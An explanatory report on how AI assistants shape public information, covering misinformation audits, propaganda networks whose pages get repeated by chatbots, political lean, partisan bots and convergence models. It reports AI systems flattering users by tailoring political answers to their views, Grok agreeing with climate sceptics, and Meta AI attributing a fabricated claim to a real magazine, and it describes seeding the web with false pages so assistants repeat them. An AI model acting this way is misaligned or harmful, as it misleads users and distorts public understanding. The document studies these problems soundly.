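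Differences between chatbots are often larger than the changes from one year to the next. Euronews (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims in 10 per cent of answers, Google's Gemini in 17 per cent, ChatGPT in 40 per cent and Inflection's Pi in 57 per cent. Perplexity's rate had risen from zero to 46 per cent in a year. A user could have gained more by switching to a better assistant than by waiting for the market to improve. But NewsGuard had not previously published scores for individual chatbots, so users could not have used its earlier tests to choose one.

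Even with public scores, people may not choose the right assistant for their question. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics, such as how to cast a ballot. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14 per cent of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged between 7 and 8 per cent.

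Claude was therefore among the best chatbots at rejecting false news and later among the worst on voting. The models had changed between the two tests, and recognising a false story is a different task from finding the current voting rule. Still, someone who chose Claude for its news score would have made a poor choice for finding out how to vote.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the website. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

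Companies often respond to these tests. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, those searches no longer produced an AI summary, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Outside testers can thus do some of what a rival newspaper does when it exposes an error. But a company can correct its answers to the 30 questions a journalist asked without becoming more accurate on other questions.

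Users provide less of this pressure. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about half of American adults who get news from chatbots have seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true. If people cannot tell which assistant is most accurate, they can hardly reward it.

### Writing for the assistant

A persuader that can get a popular assistant to repeat its claims doesn't need its own chatbot. In 2024, Axios described a network of 167 websites that posed as local American news outlets and spread stories that served Russian interests. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 of these false stories. Of 570 answers, 181 (32 per cent) repeated the story, 29 of them with a disclaimer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research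 shows*.

Web access makes this method faster. A false page can influence an answer as soon as the assistant's search finds it, before any company trains a new model. It can do this without human readers. NewsGuard found that falsehoods reached chatbots through websites and social media posts that drew little attention. A campaign that could never attract a large audience to its own site may therefore still compete with other persuaders by reaching an assistant's users.

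AI assistants often resist repeating propaganda. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six rejected the premise. ChatGPT also warned that the reported number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media.

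Meta AI did worse with a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

Overall, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude cited such sites more often in answers that failed to reject a falsehood. The sites may have misled it, or it may have found few other sources on those questions.

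In work cited by NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Suppose a persuader publishes 20 false pages about a president and 20 about a county official. A search for the president will also return hundreds of news reports, but a search for the official may return only one, or none. Assistants can judge sources instead of just counting them, but they still need to find a reliable one.

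Fact-checks can fill some of these gaps. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. But the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after writing about the claims.

False pages probably face the least opposition in local politics, since Craigslist's arrival reduced coverage of local representatives but not of national leaders. The Russian network chose to imitate local newspapers, which fits this. More competition between assistants will not necessarily bring local reporters back. If one company paid for a reporter in every county and published their stories, its rivals' assistants could use the stories too, so each company would do better to let another one pay.

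## Whether AI assistants converge on one picture or split into several

If every assistant can use the same reporting, their users may at least end up with the same account of events. Some writers expect this and hope AI will undo some of the division they blame on social media. But assistants also give different answers to different people, and some companies market theirs to one political side.

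### The case for convergence

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes converging media, which give people a more shared sense of reality, from diverging media, which give them more varied accounts of it. He thinks network television was converging, the printing press and social media were diverging, and AI assistants are converging. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which many of the conservatives in the discussion disliked. Matthews found that Claude, GPT and Gemini answered much the same way.

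Matthews gives two reasons to expect AI assistants to converge on one picture. Companies train their models on very similar text, and an assistant behaves in much the same way for everybody until a user gives it context, whereas a social media feed selects different content for each person. He isn't fully confident in this prediction. He worries most about sycophancy, though he suspects it leads to real delusions only in a minority of users after very long conversations.

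The philosopher Dan Williams developed the argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (dated 3 March 2026 by Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). Williams says social media took power away from experts, while AI is a "technocratising force" that gives it back (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He adds that companies have a commercial need for accurate, useful assistants. He also calls the thesis "highly speculative", according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade of social media*.

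Later that month, the *Financial Times* published Burn-Murdoch's test of the idea, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used survey answers from tens of thousands of Americans about policy and society to see where the most popular chatbots steer conversations. Grok pushed towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed towards the centre-left. On average, all of them pushed people with extreme views towards more moderate positions, even when they had information about the user's politics.

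An existing survey can't record how people's views change after a conversation, so this is better evidence of which way chatbots push users than of how far users move. If people choose chatbots by party, the extremes can move closer together while moderates move apart. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and each conversation moves a user a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's position, which is −2 for GPT and +2 for Grok. A conservative at +8 who uses Grok moves to 7.4, and a liberal at −8 who uses GPT moves to −7.4, so they get closer. But a moderate at +1 who uses Grok moves to 1.1, and a moderate at −1 who uses GPT moves to −1.1, so they get further apart.

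Ordinary conversations with AI assistants may not move people much in any direction. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss a policy issue with an AI model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations where it had no such instructions. In the conversations without instructions, they detected no persuasive effect and could rule out any effect large enough to matter by a threshold they had set in advance. If assistants bring people's views together, they may do it slowly, or by settling questions of fact rather than changing opinions about policy.

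A critic at the blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) disputes the comparison with social media. The critic argues that social media may have amplified polarization but didn't cause it, and that it exposes people to more viewpoints than a tightly edited newspaper or television programme. If so, replacing social media with assistants might reduce division less than Burn-Murdoch expects.

### Where the shared lean comes from

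Aldahoul and colleagues also asked 43 models to answer survey questions as an American voter would. Every model fell on the Democratic side of the scale. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models looked more moderate when the researchers compared their votes on bills with those of members of Congress. So whether chatbots pull people towards the centre depends on whether the centre is that of voters or of Congress.

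The averages also hide differences between issues. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. So two models with the same average can give very different answers about a particular policy.

Shared training data doesn't explain the lean well. For three families of models, Aldahoul and colleagues compared a version trained only to predict text with one the developer had then trained to be a helpful assistant. The text-prediction versions were mostly near the political centre, while the assistants were all close to the average strong Democrat. On the 2022 survey, the extra training moved the models left by 1.0 to 3.4 points, on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

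This is a small sample of open models, but it matters for the convergence argument. Similar politics would be hard for companies to avoid if they came from similar data, but not if they come from the later training, where a company can make different choices. Matthews's argument may hold better for factual questions, such as what a video shows, than for political ones, such as what the law on abortion should be.

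### The same question from different people

Schaul's (2026) *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in the *Washington Post* in June 2026, compared six chatbots' answers to political questions. The test gave the models no information about the user and limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten's article of the same title. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides' arguments in more than 90 per cent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides' arguments in the rest. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

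The models mostly leaned the same way but differed widely in how often they mentioned the other side. The 30-word limit may have exaggerated the lean, since it made it hard to present both sides of a dispute.

Real users reveal things about themselves as they talk. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested how assistants respond when users reveal their political views. He used the same versions of GPT, Claude and Grok as the *Post*, along with three open models. In 7,500 scripted conversations, a randomly assigned persona made small talk that revealed a political view, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

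| Assistant | Abortion answers that took no position | Average score for different groups of users when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

An answer that set out both sides without choosing one counted as taking no position, so the high figures don't mean the assistants were unhelpful. On abortion, five of the six usually declined to pick a side, which is a kind of convergence. But they didn't decline equally often for all users. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. A user who gets a balanced answer can't tell that someone else got a different one.

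These results fit Burn-Murdoch's better than they first appear to. With a strong conservative placed at 0 on the abortion scale and a strong liberal at 10, GPT's average answers to them were 4.8 and 8.4, or 3.6 points apart. GPT told them different things, but both answers lay between the two users' own positions. Grok and DeepSeek answered strong conservatives in only a minority of conversations, and those answers averaged about 0.1, almost the same as the users' own position. These averages are much less certain than GPT's because they come from fewer conversations.

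On questions with stronger evidence or wider moral agreement, the assistants mostly did not change their answers to suit the user. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every user the scientific consensus. Gemma did too, except that nearly half of its answers to sceptics took no position. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.8 with a strong sceptic. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright.

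Every assistant agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that the assistants are restrained on politics because developers chose to make them so, not because they can't adapt to users. Developers can therefore also relax that restraint. In February, Timoneda tested Grok 3 with the same script, and it gave strongly liberal users an average of 9.2 on abortion when it took a position. Grok 4.3, tested in July, gave them between 3.9 and 4.7. If answers without a position count as 5, the overall average only fell from 5.1 to 4.7, so reporting that average alone would have hidden the change.

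The two audits together suggest that assistants give the most similar answers when they have no information about the user. As assistants store more about each person, tests with anonymous users will become less representative of the answers people actually get.

### Assistants made for one side

A company can also build an assistant for one political side from the start, but the assistant doesn't always have the politics the company advertises. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its assistant, Arya, on "Christian values and conservative principles". In the *Post*'s test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left despite its branding because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers. Training on their answers would fit Aldahoul's results, because a model trained that way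 also picks up the effects of the other chatbots' later training.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a test of seven chatbots, two of them openly political. Only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, shows a different kind of split. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and describes itself as less biased than Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians, using a language classifier to estimate whether each sentence seemed to come from a supporter of conservatives or of liberals.

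One example is how the two encyclopedias describe Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signing a law that prohibits abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia reports only that he signed it, while Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Nothing in either sentence is false, but the classifier rated the writer of the Wikipedia sentence as almost certainly not a supporter of conservatives and the writer of the Grokipedia sentence as almost certainly one.

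Grokipedia's biography seemed to have a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republican politicians and 53 per cent of Democratic ones. The average difference for Democrats was close to zero. The politicians' voting records explain most of this contrast between the parties. In both encyclopedias, the author seemed more conservative the more conservatively a politician had voted in Congress, but the increase was about twice as steep in Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

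They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, and they found no extra help for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. But the stretch is larger on the right. On a scale of voting records from about −1 to +1, their formula moves a Democrat at −0.6 to the left by about 0.07 and a Republican at +0.6 to the right by about 0.20. Some of this difference may come from how Grokipedia describes politicians' positions, because the classifier can't fully separate describing those positions from taking a politician's side.

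A company can build a partisan AI product without training a separate model. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, made a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from the same version of GPT by changing its instructions and the news sites it could search. In a University of Washington study, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with a standard, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT, and members of both parties tended to lean the way their chatbot did.

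### Which assistant people choose

He and colleagues also let 293 Americans choose between the two fact-checkers. The menu listed examples of each one's sources, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Among liberals, 89 per cent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75 per cent of moderates, while 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

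Real choices on X show a similar pattern. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied about 1.67 million fact-check requests. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity's bot. In 2025, X users could consult either bot by typing its name.

People who choose different bots don't necessarily get different facts. In studies by He and colleagues, a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot both had to cite an independent fact-checking site where possible. The left-leaning bot labelled about 90 per cent of headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one between 80 and 91 per cent, depending on the study and the type of headline, so people who chose the bot from their own side usually still got the right answer.

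The bots on X agreed much less often. On posts that both had checked, Grok and Perplexity agreed 53 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent of the time one rated the claim true and the other false. This is a serious problem for the view that assistants converge on the facts, though professional fact-checkers agreed only 64 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 posts. Many of these claims were probably vague or hard to check, unlike the question of what a video shows.

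Some evidence suggests that people want neutrality. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a study in which Democrats liked left-leaning answers more than Republicans did, and Republicans liked right-leaning ones more, but both liked neutral answers best. Participants in the study by He and colleagues, which didn't offer a neutral bot, may therefore have chosen the least bad option. However, an AI label doesn't by itself make a source seem neutral. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,011 Americans rated news attributed to AI as poorly as news from the other side's outlets, and much preferred outlets that shared their politics.

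### Calling an assistant biased

People who disagree with an AI assistant can attack its reputation instead of its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured the effect of such attacks with 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, had three turns to change each person's mind.

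Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the other party. Some of them also read about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The table shows how much agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What people saw first | Fall in agreement | Gave up the belief entirely |
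|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 34% |
| Claim of bias towards the other party, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 22% |

The partisan message weakened the correction by 28 per cent, or by 23 per cent without the details about Altman. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. People who saw the stronger message wrote and argued more, so they were resisting ChatGPT rather than ignoring it.

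Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both details were true, so an attacker can make the same assistant look hostile to either party without lying. This costs a rival company or a politician far less than building a more accurate assistant.

A fourth group read that AI systems can be biased in general and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. This warning had no clear effect on the correction. Orchinik and Rand had found that a general warning greatly reduced political persuasion by AI, but they hadn't tested whether it also weakened accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result suggests that general warnings may weaken true corrections only a little, and partisan warnings more. However, the two warnings were worded differently, and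 only one mentioned manipulation.

Naming the bot can also split responses by party. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. When the researchers revealed which bot had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

Yet in a study by He and colleagues, a bot's politics made little difference to how much its verdicts changed people's trust in headlines. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about 1 point on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8, whichever side the bot was on. The main exception was that politically distant bots raised trust less when a true headline was also politically distant from the reader. Participants saw which news outlets each bot used but were never warned that the bot was biased against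 their party. They were also judging unfamiliar headlines instead of defending a belief they already held. Both differences would make a partisan reaction less likely.

The bots also persuaded people when they were wrong. In the first study, a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it by 0.96 points, while a correct verdict raised trust by 0.93 points. A bot that always gives a definite verdict must therefore be right about true headlines at least 51 per cent of the time to avoid lowering average trust in them. The bots in the study were well above that threshold. But people who accept correct verdicts from the other side's bot will often accept wrong ones from their own side's bot too.

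### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement among sources does not show that they are right. The television networks largely agreed with one another, but Matthews describes their shared view as limited and slanted. In 1961, for example, the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams concedes that expert opinion can be wrong and that AI may reduce the diversity of ideas.

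Agreement between assistants is also weak evidence that they are right when they share sources. Suppose three assistants are each wrong about 10 claims in 100. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same claim only once in 1,000. If instead 8 of each assistant's 10 errors come from a misleading source that all three use, they will share about 8 errors per 100 claims. A user who checks the first assistant's answers with the second will then catch only about a fifth of the first one's errors.

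One benefit of the disagreement between Grok and Perplexity is that it alerts users who consult both to possible errors. When one bot rates a claim true and the other rates it false, at least one is wrong. If the bots had copied each other, they would have agreed more often, and users would have had fewer of these warnings.

AI can also create shared errors by learning from people whom it has already influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this. In the model, everyone starts with one independent piece of evidence about some number, then repeatedly revises their estimate towards those of the people they listen to. An AI averages people's current estimates, and people give some weight to that average. Under fairly general conditions, everyone eventually agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between that consensus and the average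 of all the original evidence the *learning gap*.

In an example with invented numbers, a town is estimating the cost of a bridge. Four-fifths of residents belong to a majority group whose evidence averages $12 million, and the rest belong to a minority whose evidence averages $4 million. The best estimate from all the evidence is $10.4 million. But residents hear too much from the majority, giving it 90 per cent of the influence, so without AI they settle on $11.2 million.

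In the next case, everyone also gives 30 per cent weight to an AI. A slowly updated AI keeps 90 per cent of its previous answer each round, and a quickly updated one keeps 10 per cent. The table shows what the town ends up believing.

| Whose views the AI learns from | Slow updates | Fast updates |
|---|---|---|
| Each group in proportion to its size | $10.6 million | $11.0 million |
| 95% from the majority | $11.5 million | $11.3 million |

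When the AI learns from representative data and updates slowly, it preserves much of the minority's original evidence and nearly closes the learning gap. When it updates quickly, it mostly repeats beliefs that residents have already formed by giving the majority too much weight. An AI that learns mainly from the majority makes the town's estimate worse at either speed. The residents agree completely in all four cases, so they can't use their agreement to judge how accurate they are.

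A developer who knew exactly how the town's residents influenced one another could correct for the imbalance. Acemoglu and colleagues study a developer who doesn't know this and needs a way of weighting the data that helps across many plausible societies. They prove that such weightings exist when updates are slow enough, but that essentially none do when updates are too fast. They also show that several specialised AIs, each learning from people who know about a particular topic, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

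This is an argument for variety in what AIs learn from, which is different from having many companies. The model includes no one who is trying to mislead, and it assumes people get no new evidence after the start. Fast updates would look better if the world were changing, because an assistant that kept an old answer would often be wrong.

Real versions of this loop may already exist. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so one model's descriptions of politicians can become another's source. AI may also replace some of the independent checking that could expose its errors. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes research on Community Notes, where X's users write and rate fact-checks of one another's posts. In the three months after Grok became available on the site, fewer people contributed, and they wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier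 trend. Other changes at X could have contributed to the decline.

### Concentration, switching and neutrality rules

OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million users. A company of that size has customers in every party and, like the three networks, good reason to avoid offending any of them. Timoneda adds that the biggest companies face the most scrutiny, so a partisan answer does them more harm. Concentration therefore probably favours convergence, at least in what assistants tell users they know nothing about. It does less to stop assistants from giving different users different answers, because users don't see the answers others get and so aren't offended by them. Concentration also spreads one company's mistakes to far more people.

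Difficulty in switching assistants can help or harm public epistemics. On X, where changing fact-checkers takes no effort, people sorted themselves by party. Someone whose assistant stores her documents and remembers years of conversations is less likely to leave because it contradicts her about immigration. That gives the company more freedom to tell her unwelcome truths, but it also leaves her less able to punish the company if it becomes careless or partisan.

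Governments can also push assistants to converge. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and in December the government moved to require its AI suppliers to measure political bias in their models. Under the December guidance, models should be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

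The rule covers sales to the government, but a company may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions. The rule's main provision would then make assistants' standard answers more alike, while its exception lets answers differ from user to user. Free Systems worries that companies will use this exception to guess people's politics and adjust answers without telling them. It proposes that assistants give a neutral answer first and then offer a menu of openly labelled perspectives. A user who picks "libertarian" from a menu at least knows that other answers exist. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that the information scientist Ceren Budak similarly wants companies to disclose the values they build into their systems.

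Neutrality and truth can also conflict. If one party accepts the evidence on climate change and the other rejects it, an assistant that gives both positions equal weight is neutral between the parties but misleading about the science. Somebody has to decide which questions count as matters of opinion. If each company decides for itself, users can discover a bad decision by comparing assistants. This may not work if one large customer decides for all the companies, because every assistant could make the same mistake.
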